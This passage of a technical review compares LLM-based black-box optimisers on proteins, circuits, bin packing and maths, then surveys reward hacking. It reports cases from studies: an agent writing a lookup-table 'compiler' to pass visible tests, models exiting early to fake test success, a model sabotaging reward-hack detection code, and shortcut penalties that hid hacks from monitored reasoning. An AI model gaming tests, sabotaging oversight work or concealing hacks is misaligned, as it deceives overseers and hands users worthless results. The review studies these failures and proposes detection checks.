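The gain is large at 500 evaluations but uncertain by 4,000. Replay instead made GRPO overfit to early candidates. Because POETS stores the weights, a branch that assigned zero weight to a lucky early output never trains on it, however often it reappears. On average, about six of the 16 branches assign zero weight to any given output.

### Results on AIME problems

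Menet and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on AIME competition problems, where a correct final answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0. In one experiment, they trained the model on the AIME 2026 problems for 20 passes and tested it on the same problems. This measures how well a method learns a fixed set of questions, but doesn't measure how well it handles new ones. In the other experiment, they trained the model on problems from 1983 to 2024 for about one pass and tested it on the held-out 2026 problems.

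POETS outperformed GRPO when questions repeated, either through many passes or through replay. GRPO tended to settle on poor solutions to questions it had already seen. On AIME, however, POETS also had final-layer adapters with their own, much higher learning rate, while GRPO had no adapter, so some of the gain could come from this difference rather than from the number of policies. Menet and colleagues acknowledge this and also compared the methods on programming problems, using the same adapter arrangement for both.

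### What the theorem covers

Menet and colleagues prove that regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T\gamma_T}$, where $\gamma_T$ is again the information gain, and say that POETS inherits this bound. The theorem covers exact Thompson sampling with a KL penalty. It assumes that the true score is a random draw from a Gaussian process, and that each step draws a reward function from the exact distribution given all the data so far. POETS instead has 16 approximate draws, which it updates by single gradient steps. Unlike ToSFiT's bound, the POETS bound has no term for how far the trained model falls short of the ideal policy, so it can't be used to work out how much the approximation increases regret.

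The bound is also in terms of *soft regret*, which is how far a policy's score minus its KL penalty falls below the best possible value. The comparison is therefore with the best penalised policy, not the highest-scoring output. The full bound includes a factor that grows only logarithmically with the number of possible outputs, but it is still about 25 for $10^{130}$ proteins.

Sharing the trunk is another departure from the theory. If the trunk's activations don't distinguish good outputs from bad ones, all 16 policies make the same mistake and their agreement looks like certainty. The trunk also learns from every rollout that any policy gives nonzero weight, so a lucky output still affects the policies that gave it zero weight. On the molecule tasks, training the trunk made both POETS and GRPO worse, and Menet and colleagues froze it.

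The branches need a much higher learning rate than the trunk to keep the policies different, and the right value varies widely between tasks. It was 0.01 for proteins, 0.002 for the FAQ task, 0.0005 for quantum circuits and 0.00004 for bin packing. Menet and colleagues found that in the best run of their learning-rate test, the differences between policies rose almost to their maximum within the first 5% of the budget and then shrank slowly. A user can treat this pattern as a sign of a good setting and stop bad trials early, but with a budget of 4,000 evaluations, each trial still uses about 200.

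### UG-TTT, a second test of the idea

UG-TTT (uncertainty-guided test-time training), which Riaz and colleagues also published in May 2026, adds an ensemble to TTT-Discover. It trains five LoRA adapters in the attention layers of a frozen Qwen3-8B. Unlike POETS, it turns their disagreement into an explicit bonus. At each token, it computes

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} H(p_k),$$

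where $H$ is entropy, $p_k$ is adapter $k$'s distribution over the next token and $\bar p$ is the average of the five distributions. If every adapter gives two tokens a probability of one half each, both terms are 1 bit and the disagreement is zero, because the adapters agree that either token will do. If some adapters are certain of one token and the rest are certain of the other, the second term is zero and the disagreement is positive. The program averages the top 7% of tokens in each rollout and adds a bonus to the advantages of rollouts with above-average disagreement.

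All five adapters train on the same rollouts with equal weights, and in pilot runs they became nearly identical within two or three epochs. Riaz and colleagues therefore added a *regulariser*, a term in the loss that pushes the adapters to respond to different directions of their input. Without it, disagreement on the circle-packing problem fell from 0.022 to 0.0000066.

The table compares the best results after 384 rollouts with those of the much larger TTT-Discover runs.

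| Problem | TTT-Discover, 384 rollouts | UG-TTT, 384 rollouts | TTT-Discover, 25,600 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.567 | 1.561 | 1.503 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher) | 0.8532 | 0.8563 | 0.9591 |
| Circle packing (higher) | 2.6302 | 2.6359 | 2.6359 |
| Erdős's minimum-overlap problem (lower) | 0.3821 | 0.3822 | 0.3809 |

UG-TTT matched the best known circle packing with 384 rollouts, which is impressive. On the other problems, it did not come close to the results of the large runs, which used a 120-billion-parameter model, and its results differed from the small baseline's by less than 0.5%. With one run per problem, differences that small could be due to chance.

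The result on the second inequality also depends on a setting that Riaz and colleagues chose after a comparison on that same problem. UG-TTT can save tokens by cutting short the reasoning in rollouts with low disagreement. With this feature on, it scored 0.8415 on the second inequality, below the baseline. Riaz and colleagues turned the feature off for that inequality and for Erdős's problem, and left it on for the other two problems.

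The evidence for variety is stronger. UG-TTT ended with a wider mix of algorithms on all four problems. On the second inequality, 13 of its 30 best programs used either a standard differential-evolution solver or gradient-based search, compared with none of the baseline's 30. It is less clear that uncertainty produced this variety. The regulariser pushes the adapters apart regardless of the amount of evidence, so their disagreement need not shrink as evidence grows. Removing the regulariser also removed the bonus in practice, because the adapters no longer disagreed. Separating the two effects would require a run with the regulariser but without the bonus.

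## Head-to-head results and what each method requires

Menet and colleagues present POETS as the first black-box optimiser that accounts for epistemic uncertainty and needs neither a reward model nor an instruction-following language model. They support this with a table comparing five methods. An earlier table in *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* compares seven. The table below covers more methods and changes some of the labels.

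| Method | Instruction following | Weight access | Gradients | Surrogate | Aware of uncertainty | Risk of diversity collapse | Main added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with past scores (OPRO, the "FIBO" baseline) | Yes | No | No | None | Doubtful | High | Long prompts |
| Evolutionary search | Usually | No | No | None | No | Moderate | Parents in every prompt |
| GRPO | No | Yes | Yes | None | No | High | Training, and a score for every rollout |
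| TTT-Discover | Yes, to improve earlier solutions | Yes | Yes | None | Only through visit counts | High at small budgets | Training and a large budget |
| Evolution strategies | No | Yes | No | None | No | Lower than GRPO | Very many scored answers |
| ToSFiT | No | Yes | Yes | Gaussian process on text features | Yes | Low | Finding good features, and training |
| LlMBO | No | Yes | No | Gaussian process on 1–8 adapter coefficients | Yes | Unknown | 256 scored answers per setting |
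| BOReFT | In preparation | Activations | In preparation | Gaussian process on a 64-number code | Yes | Moderate | 1,000–3,000 example outputs with descriptions |
| POETS | No | Yes | Yes | None | Yes, once the policies differ | Low | 8% more time and 17% more memory than one policy |

The most doubtful label in the original tables is "uncertainty aware" for the FIBO baseline. The baseline is an ordinary chat model, unlike the network that Sutter and colleagues trained, and its only link to Thompson sampling is a prompt that describes its task as Bayesian optimisation.

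The collapse ratings are also debatable. *POETS* rates the risk of collapse as low for EvoSearch and high for FIBO, but neither method changes the model's weights, so neither policy can collapse in the strict sense. If the rating refers to the variety of outputs, "low" understates the risk for evolutionary search, because one idea can take over a population.

*POETS* also lists ToSFiT as needing a reward model, but users mainly need to know whether good features exist for its surrogate. LlMBO and BOReFT avoid that question by fitting their surrogates to their own controls. *How Low Can You Go* points out that LlMBO is also easy to spread over several machines, because they only have to exchange pass counts and a few coefficients.

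### Quantum circuits

The table gives the average best-seen score over 25 runs on the seven-qubit circuit task in *POETS*. All the language-model methods use Qwen3-8B, and the times are for one batch of 16 circuits.

| Evaluations | FIBO baseline | ToSFiT | EvoSearch | GRPO | POETS, replaying four batches | Genetic algorithm | Mutation-only search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 10.26 | 10.34 | 10.86 | 10.11 | 10.31 | 9.56 | 9.57 |
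| 500 | 10.29 | 10.50 | 10.95 | 10.11 | 10.45 | 9.89 | 10.10 |
| 1,000 | 10.31 | 10.81 | 11.00 | 10.11 | 10.77 | 10.32 | 10.65 |
| 2,000 | 10.20 | 11.04 | 11.07 | 10.16 | 11.15 | 11.12 | 11.54 |
| 4,000 | 10.36 | 11.27 | 11.17 | 10.16 | 11.39 | 12.42 | 12.58 |
| 8,000 | 10.39 | 11.58 | 11.37 | 10.31 | 11.52 | 12.92 | 12.93 |
| Time per batch | 31.3 s | 13.7 s | 19.4 s | 7.1 s | 9.9 s | 0.0 s | 0.0 s |

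The last two methods use no language model. Both start from an empty circuit and change its gates at random. The genetic algorithm also combines gates from two parent circuits. Menet and colleagues call the mutation-only method a "(1+16) evolution strategy", but it changes circuits rather than model weights.

EvoSearch scores highest through 1,000 evaluations, and mutation-only search scores highest from 2,000 onwards. At 8,000, the genetic algorithm scores 12.92 and ToSFiT, the best language-model method, scores 11.58. Menet and colleagues write that the classical methods overtake the others at 8,000 evaluations, but in their table both are already more than a point ahead at 4,000.

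The language model's prior knowledge explains the early lead. EvoSearch scores 10.86 after 250 evaluations, and the genetic algorithm needs between 1,000 and 2,000 to reach that score. The classical methods have the advantage that changing a gate never causes a syntax error, but they need gate-level operators written for the task. Menet and colleagues also tuned the mutation rates with a grid search whose evaluations don't appear in the table. The language models had to write each circuit in at most 512 tokens, which may have limited their final scores.

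The table has no standard errors, so the small gaps between ToSFiT, POETS and EvoSearch may not be meaningful. FIBO's average best-seen score drops from 10.31 to 10.20, which can't happen if both averages cover the same runs, so one of these entries is suspect.

*FinHardBench* (2026) found a similar crossover when choosing among 432 hardware designs for financial computing. With 24 evaluations, the two best language models were the only methods to find the optimum in all five runs. Simulated annealing, a classical random search, did so with 48, and Bayesian optimisation with 96.

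### Proteins

On the protein task, Menet and colleagues compared models of very different sizes. The table again gives the time per batch and the average best-seen score over 25 runs, with standard errors.

| Method | Model | Time | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POETS | ProtGPT2, 0.7B | 7 s | 38.5 ± 2.7 | 67.5 ± 4.5 | 78.5 ± 4.9 | 82.3 ± 4.9 |
| POETS, replaying four batches | ProtGPT2, 0.7B | 8 s | 70.4 ± 4.6 | 80.4 ± 5.1 | 86.0 ± 4.9 | 92.1 ± 4.8 |
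| EvoSearch | Qwen3, 8B | 15 s | −3.9 ± 5.2 | 14.1 ± 5.0 | 20.7 ± 4.4 | 26.9 ± 4.0 |
| EvoSearch | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 284B | 125 s | 7.5 ± 2.8 | 35.8 ± 4.6 | 68.8 ± 3.6 | 95.8 ± 3.2 |
| Genetic algorithm | None | 0 s | −10.6 ± 0.3 | 1.4 ± 0.3 | 16.4 ± 0.4 | 35.3 ± 0.4 |
| Mutation-only search | None | 0 s | 7.6 ± 0.5 | 25.4 ± 0.4 | 47.7 ± 0.4 | 72.3 ± 0.7 |

At 500 evaluations, POETS with the small protein model is far ahead of everything else. By 4,000, EvoSearch with the 284B model has caught up and leads by 3.7 points, which is less than the standard error of the difference (about 5.8). But 4,000 evaluations take about 33 minutes on one H200 processor for POETS with replay and 8.7 hours on two for EvoSearch, roughly 31 times as much processor time.

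Mutation-only search, which uses no model, beat the 8B general model at every budget, and the genetic algorithm had also passed the 8B model by 4,000 evaluations. Menet and colleagues conclude that the classical methods perform significantly worse than both POETS and EvoSearch, but for EvoSearch this is true only of the 284B version, and even that version only ties with mutation-only search at 500 evaluations.

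The table has no results for EvoSearch with a protein model or POETS with a general model, so it doesn't separate the effect of the optimiser from that of the model. It is good evidence for using a specialist model where one exists, but weaker evidence for policy ensembles. Comparing POETS with GRPO on the same model is a better test of the ensemble.

### Bin packing and FAQ refinement

The bin-packing results are shares of excess bins, so lower is better. Only the 5,000-item sequences guided the search.

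| Method | Evaluations | 5,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit, a textbook rule | None | 3.98% | 3.90% |
| FunSearch | 1,000,000 | 0.68% | 0.32% |
| EvoSearch, average run | 4,000 | 0.85% ± 0.03 | 0.61% ± 0.03 |
| GRPO, average run | 4,000 | 1.05% ± 0.05 | 1.01% ± 0.19 |
| POETS, average run | 4,000 | 1.02% ± 0.03 | 0.71% ± 0.03 |
| EvoSearch, best of 25 runs | 100,000 | 0.64% | 0.41% |
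| GRPO, best of 25 runs | 100,000 | 0.76% | 0.56% |
| POETS, best of 25 runs | 100,000 | 0.83% | 0.44% |

EvoSearch outperforms GRPO and POETS in every equal-budget comparison. The best of its 25 runs also beat FunSearch on the shorter sequences with a tenth of the evaluations, though FunSearch's program did better on the longer ones. EvoSearch had a head start because its population began with a working packing rule. The prompts for GRPO and POETS included no working rule and asked the model to avoid textbook ones.

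On the shorter sequences, the ranking of GRPO and POETS depends on the number of runs. Their average runs are about equal, but GRPO has the better result from 25 runs. Oved and colleagues found such reversals among evolutionary systems too. They also found that the best way to split a budget differs between systems. On PRISM, with a tenth of the full budget, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. A comparison that uses the same split for every system can therefore unintentionally favour one of them.

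Menet and colleagues reported that ToSFiT was the most sample-efficient method they tested on FAQ refinement. Using a model with 8 billion parameters instead of 1.7 billion helped a lot on this task and much less on circuits, perhaps because writing a good FAQ answer is closer to what the models learned in pretraining. On circuits, EvoSearch led at small budgets and POETS needed replay to match ToSFiT. Their later paper therefore overstates the circuit results when it describes POETS as the only method with consistently state-of-the-art sample efficiency across the tasks tested, even without replay.

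### Hidden words and molecules

Agarwal and colleagues compared BOReFT with a different set of methods, including AutoDiscovery and SDPO-TTT. AutoDiscovery explores a tree of prompts. SDPO-TTT trains the model during the search to imitate a copy of itself that has seen feedback on the latest guess. The Semantle runs used the same ten hidden words as BOReFT's ablations, with three runs per word and 500 guesses per run.

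Agarwal and colleagues ran the competing methods on the original model and again after *supervised fine-tuning*, which trained the model to reproduce BOReFT's 3,072 training words. The arrows show the change from before fine-tuning to after.

| Method | Unseen words found (of 15) | Training words found (of 15) | Guesses outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 3 → 2 | 7 → 4 | 71% → 21% |
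| BOPRO | 3 → 0 | 5 → 5 | 80% → 20% |
| MiGrATe | 1 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 63% → 62% |
| AutoDiscovery | 0 → 1 | 0 → 2 | 74% → 15% |
| Repeated sampling | 0 → 1 | 0 → 3 | 56% → 12% |
| SDPO-TTT | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 68% → 68% |
| BOReFT | 8 | 6 | 69% |

BOReFT found the unseen word in eight of 15 runs, compared with three each for OPRO and BOPRO. Even if the runs were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 13% of the time, and they are not independent, because each word was used in three runs. On the training words, OPRO was slightly ahead. BOReFT's lead on unseen words is promising, but five words are too few to establish it.

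For molecules, the table gives the average predicted activity over five runs before supervised fine-tuning, with the best run in brackets.

| Method | DRD2 | GSK3β | JNK3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | 0.965 (1.000) | 0.402 (0.430) | 0.356 (0.410) |
| BOPRO | 0.253 (1.000) | 0.470 (0.630) | 0.284 (0.420) |
| MiGrATe | 0.880 (1.000) | 0.452 (0.580) | 0.216 (0.260) |
| Repeated sampling | 0.346 (0.717) | 0.310 (0.590) | 0.106 (0.110) |
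| BOReFT | 0.645 (0.782) | 0.446 (0.670) | 0.370 (0.940) |

OPRO is far ahead of BOReFT on DRD2. BOReFT has the best single run on the other two targets, but it leads on average only on JNK3, because of one run that scored 0.940. BOReFT's other four JNK3 runs average 0.23, while OPRO's average 0.34 without its best run. OPRO is therefore the better choice for a single run on JNK3, though BOReFT might be preferable if five runs are possible.

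Menet and colleagues report that POETS also beat GRPO on these three targets, but they used a different score, so neither experiment shows how POETS compares with BOReFT.

### Why supervised fine-tuning hurt the baselines

The supervised fine-tuning was meant to make the comparison fairer by giving every method the data that BOReFT had learned from, but it made several of the other methods worse, for reasons shown in the appendix of *BOReFT*.

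After ten passes over the training words, OPRO, BOPRO and AutoDiscovery mostly guessed words from that list. When the hidden word was not on the list, only about a fifth of their guesses could have been right. Repeated sampling also tended to guess training words, which helped it find three of them when they were the hidden words, up from none.

But OPRO also found four of the training words instead of seven, which a narrower vocabulary can't explain. A plausible reason is that the model became worse at using the scores in its prompt, since fine-tuning had taught it to write a word in response to a prompt without scores.

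The low-activity molecules used to train BOReFT scored at most 0.029 for DRD2. Fine-tuning the language model on them taught it to generate inactive molecules, and OPRO's average DRD2 score fell from 0.965 to 0.145. Across the molecule tasks, the share of OPRO's proposals that repeated earlier ones rose from 22% to 54%. BOReFT learned from the same molecules, but its codes can be mixed and its language model stays frozen. Fine-tuning hurt MiGrATe less, probably because MiGrATe keeps training during the search.

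Neither version of the comparison is entirely fair. Before fine-tuning, only BOReFT has the extra data. Fine-tuning gives the other methods that data too, but in a form that harms their performance. In the molecule runs, all methods also started from the same ten molecules, which were generated from BOReFT's own code space.

### How fair are the comparisons?

In all these studies, the developers of one method also ran the competing methods, and small choices can make a baseline perform badly. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* used a substitution rate of 0.05 for its classical evolutionary baseline, or about 15 changes in a 300-letter protein. When the same group tuned this rate for *POETS*, the genetic algorithm worked best at 0.00125, or about 0.4 changes. With tuned rates and gate-level operators, classical search performed best on the circuit task.

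The MiGrATe comparison also calls for caution, because MiGrATe found 71% of the hidden words in its own paper but one of 30 in Agarwal and colleagues' runs, which had half the budget and a different embedding model for the score. Agarwal and colleagues also tested only one configuration of AutoDiscovery, but tried several kernels and acquisition functions for BOReFT. The *POETS* experiments are more careful in one respect, because Menet and colleagues mostly tuned the learning rates for GRPO and reused them for POETS, which should favour GRPO.

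Menet and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning. They explain that GRPO learns poorly when a single score has to cover a very long output, and that reasoning would have multiplied computing time that had already reached 145,000 GPU-hours. In preliminary tests, reasoning made EvoSearch at least ten times slower and did not improve its best score. But prompt-based methods rely on the model to work out what the scores have in common, so they have the most to gain from better reasoning. These results are therefore weak evidence about prompting a current frontier model that reasons at length.

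ToSFiT's unusually predictive features, by contrast, bias the comparison in its favour. Its results are best read as what a Gaussian process can do with nearly ideal features. POETS had no such help, so its similar scores on circuits are more impressive.

The tables in *POETS* omit repeated sampling, although Gideoni and colleagues found that simple baselines compared well with ShinkaEvolve at every budget up to $20. The earlier ToSFiT experiments included repeated sampling, and its best score soon stopped rising.

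The comparisons cover few tasks, and one group designed both the FAQ and circuit tasks. None of the tables above includes TTT-Discover, LlMBO or evolution strategies on the weights, so we can't use these results to rank them against POETS or BOReFT. The ranking of methods also changes from task to task. EvoSearch wins at bin packing but loses on proteins with a model of the same size, and a different method wins on circuits.

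### When an evaluation takes a second or a day

The best choice also depends on how long an evaluation takes. In the protein table, four methods reach a score of about 70 after very different numbers of evaluations. If the user can score 16 proteins at once, either with a program that takes one second or in a laboratory that takes one day, each batch takes that long plus the method's own computing time.

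| Method | Evaluations (score reached) | Batches | One-second program | One-day assay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutation-only search | 4,000 (72.3) | 250 | 4.2 minutes | 250 days |
| POETS, replaying four batches | 500 (70.4) | 32 | 4.8 minutes | 32 days |
| POETS | 1,000 (67.5) | 63 | 8.4 minutes | 63 days |
| EvoSearch, 284B | 2,000 (68.8) | 125 | 4.4 hours | 125 days |

Mutation-only search needs no graphics processor and is the fastest method with the one-second program, but it is the slowest by a wide margin with the assay. EvoSearch moves from last with the program to third with the assay, where its computing time no longer matters. Mutation-only search and POETS with replay take equally long when a batch takes about 1.2 seconds to score.

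The laboratory figures leave out tuning. Testing three learning rates for the POETS adapters, with 200 evaluations each, would add 38 days and more than double the time for POETS with replay. Mutation-only search would also need evaluations to tune its rates.

For high scores on circuits, mutation-only search is the better choice however long an evaluation takes, so the same trade-off doesn't arise. It reaches 11.54 after 2,000 evaluations, while POETS and ToSFiT need about 8,000. For a score of 10.8, EvoSearch needs at most 250 evaluations and mutation-only search needs more than 1,000, so EvoSearch would be the better choice if evaluations were slow.

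## When a rising score stops meaning better outputs

The comparisons above rank methods by the scores they reach, which is useful only if a higher score means a better output. Write $u(y)$ for how well an output serves the user's purpose, $r(y)$ for the given score, and $\hat r(y)$ for a learned reward model's estimate of that score. Training against the reward model then involves two errors:

$$\hat r(y) - u(y) = \underbrace{\hat r(y) - r(y)}_{\text{the model's mistakes}} + \underbrace{r(y) - u(y)}_{\text{the score's own faults}}.$$

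Querying the score directly avoids the errors of a learned reward model, but the score can still be a poor measure of quality. A program can pass a test suite and fail on other inputs, and a protein with a good instability index can still fall apart in the laboratory. Reward hacking, described earlier as exploiting a reward model's errors, can therefore also mean exploiting flaws in the score itself.

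When the score is the goal itself, a higher score means a better output. For example, if the task is to pack circles with the largest sum of radii, and an exact checker confirms that no circles overlap, a packing with a larger sum is better, however the search found it. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) states that optimisation will eventually exploit any proxy used as a reward, which is too strong a claim for such tasks.

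### What carries over from learned reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the first error on its own. They used a large reward model in place of human judges to label training data for smaller reward models, then optimised a policy against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose, peaked and fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. For best-of-N sampling, the large model's score followed the curve $d(a - bd)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the score peaks at $d = 5$ and returns to its starting value at $d = 10$. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe.

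The selection effect behind this curve also occurs when the scorer is a fixed program. Suppose one output in 10,000 exploits a bug and gets a perfect score. A search that draws 100 outputs has a 1% chance of finding it, and a search that draws 25,600, as TTT-Discover does, has a 92% chance. Any search that finds it will rank it first, and a policy gradient will then make it more common. A stronger search therefore needs a scorer that is harder to exploit.

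Quality is less likely to decline smoothly when the score comes from a test suite than when it comes from a reward model. A reward model makes small mistakes almost everywhere, and more labelled data reduces them. A test suite is right about the inputs it checks and gives no information about the rest, so quality can drop from good to worthless in one step. Drawing more samples doesn't fix this, but a programmer can read the test suite and repair it, which nobody can do with a neural network.

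### GRPO on public and private tests

Menet and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 175 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, scoring each program by the share of public tests it passed. Each problem has few public tests, so a program can pass them all and still be wrong. They therefore also measured how many programs passed all the private tests. GRPO overfitted to the public tests, while the POETS ensemble's improvement carried over to the private tests.

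The test conditions put GRPO at a disadvantage. To match the architecture of POETS, Menet and colleagues gave GRPO an extra adapter on the final layer with its own, higher learning rate, which is not how people normally run it. Both methods also replayed the last four batches, and replay had already made GRPO overfit on other tasks. The result is good evidence that an ensemble tolerates fast learning and repeated data better than a single policy does, but weak evidence about GRPO in its usual form.

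Menet and colleagues count this as less reward hacking, but they don't describe the failing programs. Their curves don't distinguish a program with hard-coded answers from a general solution that misses an edge case. The ensemble's random reweighting protects only against isolated programs that score well by luck. If hundreds of programs exploit the same gap in the tests, every policy will learn from some of them.

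The pattern is similar in bin packing, but POETS leads GRPO by only about one and a half standard errors on the longer, unseen sequences.

### The conciseness experiment

Qiu and colleagues tested whether evolution strategies (ES) exploit a faulty reward less than GRPO does. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to give short answers, using as the reward the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. A single stray symbol in reply to "3 + 5" therefore scored as well as "8". They trained on two questions and tested on eight others, such as one asking for the capital of France, with four random seeds per setting.

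GRPO sometimes learned to write short strings of nonsensical symbols when the KL coefficient was 0 or 0.01. Larger coefficients prevented this. ES had no KL penalty and reached similar rewards without producing nonsense. The published averages exclude the runs that hacked the reward, so they don't show how often this happened or how far those policies moved from the original model.

Qiu and colleagues attribute the difference partly to ES optimising a whole neighbourhood of weights. They argue that the weights near a hacked solution usually don't score well. But nothing about this reward makes that likely. If a model answers everything with one symbol, slightly altered copies would probably do the same and score just as well.

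Qiu and colleagues' other explanation is more convincing. GRPO samples every token at random, so it has many chances to draw a nonsense symbol and reinforce it. Their ES used greedy decoding, so a symbol could affect the score only if it became the most likely token in one of the altered models. Running ES with random sampling would test this. They also suggest that noise on the weights smooths out a jagged reward, but say they have no direct evidence for this yet.

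The 2026 conference poster from Qiu and colleagues lists less reward hacking among the advantages of evolution strategies (ES). The evidence is a narrow basis for a general claim, since it comes from one model trained on two questions. The reward also ignored correctness, so the correctness of the ES-trained model's answers came from earlier behaviour that survived training.

### The same fault without training

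A frozen model can also exploit a score if it repeatedly receives feedback, which researchers call *in-context reward hacking*. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), one model both edited and judged college application essays for five rounds. Three people also graded each version using the same written criteria. With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores climbed well above the human scores and stayed there, while the human scores fell in the last round.

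When a second copy of the judge was given each essay without the earlier conversation, its scores stayed close to the human graders' scores. Scores were clearly inflated only when the editor and the judge were given the same amount of history. The problem was milder with GPT-4. A language model used as the scorer should therefore be given one output at a time and no information about the search.

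Programs that run tests don't have this weakness, but their tests can be wrong. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) swapped the expected outputs of two public tests in each of 184 programming problems. A model then revised its program for up to eight turns, seeing one failed test each time. All six models they tried, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved fewer problems after revising than before. Claude's accuracy kept falling from turn to turn, although it had kept rising when the tests were correct.

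Hard-coded answers were relatively rare in most models. More often the model treated its first reading of the problem as a mistake and solved a different problem, which is hard to spot because the resulting code looks reasonable. Whether trusting a wrong test counts as hacking is arguable, but the loop still replaced correct programs with incorrect ones. Both models date from 2025, so newer ones may resist bad feedback better.

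### Program searches that exploit their evaluators

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. The most extreme case was a C compiler. The agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table and wrote a "compiler" that looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the search had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search kept the table because only the visible score counted.

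Deliberate exploits like this were rare. A more typical failure was a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its features didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap. That is a loose use of "reward hacking", since it includes unfinished work, but the distinction hardly matters to someone who planned to use the database.

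An earlier version of the study measured how the problem grows during a search on 43 GPU-programming tasks. The real score was the training speed of a whole model that used the new code. After 10 steps, the share of runs that improved the visible score was 26 percentage points higher than the share that improved the real score. After 100 steps, the gap was 58 points. The gap probably overstates the exploitation, because measurement noise can hide small real gains. If a piece of code takes 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast saves only 0.5%.

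Evolutionary search has the same problem, as in the earlier example of the program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions. In mathematics, a checker that tests an inequality at 1,000 points can accept a function that violates it between those points. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems and concluded that the choice of verifier strongly affects the quality of its results.

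### What exploitation does to a trained model

Training a model on a score it exploits can change how it behaves on other tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as exiting with a success code before any test can fail. They then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that were vulnerable to these tricks.

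The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training afterwards fixed its behaviour in chat but not on agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the cheating continued. The researchers supplied the tricks and chose vulnerable environments, so the study shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often.

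Later work has mostly measured whether cheating itself spreads. Zhao and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (2026), in which supervised fine-tuning on data with 1% cheating examples led to severe hacking during later reinforcement learning. They also cite a benchmark by Thaman (2026), in which reinforcement learning raised the exploit rate from 0.6% to 13.9%. Chen and colleagues counted Qwen3 8B's faulty revisions in response to swapped tests, before and after training it to write code.

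| Version of Qwen3 8B | Hard-coded answers | Logic bent to fit the test | Different problem solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73 | 67 | 89 | 229 |
| After training on correct feedback | 435 | 171 | 249 | 855 |
| After training that included swapped tests | 15 | 6 | 64 | 85 |

Training on correct feedback made the model rely too heavily on feedback, and adding wrong tests to the training data largely fixed this. The fix slightly lowered accuracy on LiveCodeBench, perhaps because the model also became less responsive to valid corrections.

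Penalising a model for mentioning shortcuts can hide them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. Terms associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the 26% rise applies to the hacks themselves, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while mentioned ones became about 10% less common. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer reach the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

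None of these lasting changes can happen when the weights stay fixed, as in evolutionary search or a prompt loop. An exploit then remains only in the stored outputs. Those outputs can still be worthless, and a model with access to tools can still do damage during the run. Training a model on the outputs later also brings back the wider risk. Test-time training is an intermediate case because it changes the model's behaviour through an adapter, but deleting the adapter removes whatever the model learned, as long as nobody reuses the adapter. It is unknown whether a few dozen updates on one exploited problem can cause wider misbehaviour.

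### Five checks, in order

Comparing the visible score with a held-out score can help show whether outputs are still improving. The held-out score should test different kinds of cases from the visible one, such as longer inputs or combinations of features. If the visible score keeps rising while the held-out score stays flat, the search is probably exploiting the visible scorer or overfitting to it.

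This check misses any fault that both scores share. Claude's C Compiler, a 186,000-line program that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed all of a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. Zhao and colleagues found that it passed only 83.3% of their hidden tests, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so holding back half of it would not have revealed the problem.

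The best time to read the top outputs is just after a sudden jump in the best-seen score. A quick reading would have exposed the lookup-table compiler, or a schedule with 297 transactions missing. Outputs are easier to check when the search can change only a small part of the program. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes an AlphaEvolve project that evolved a single function and kept the simulation and scoring fixed. This made it feasible to tell when a perfect score came from weak tests or a scoring defect.

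Reading outputs misses subtle changes of meaning, and no one can judge a protein by reading its sequence. The model's written reasoning left out about one hack in nine even at the start of Google's run. Asking the model to review its own search is also unreliable. When Zhao and colleagues did this after every improvement, the share of runs with only apparent gains fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on GPU programs but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a set of algorithm-design problems.

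**Length and diversity** take almost no compute to measure and use no evaluations. If outputs steadily get longer or shorter, or suddenly all look alike, that is a reason to read them. But the nonsense answers in the conciseness experiment could have exactly the right length, and a search that is working properly also loses variety as it converges. High variety can also be misleading, as in the run where 69 distinct programs exploited the same gap.

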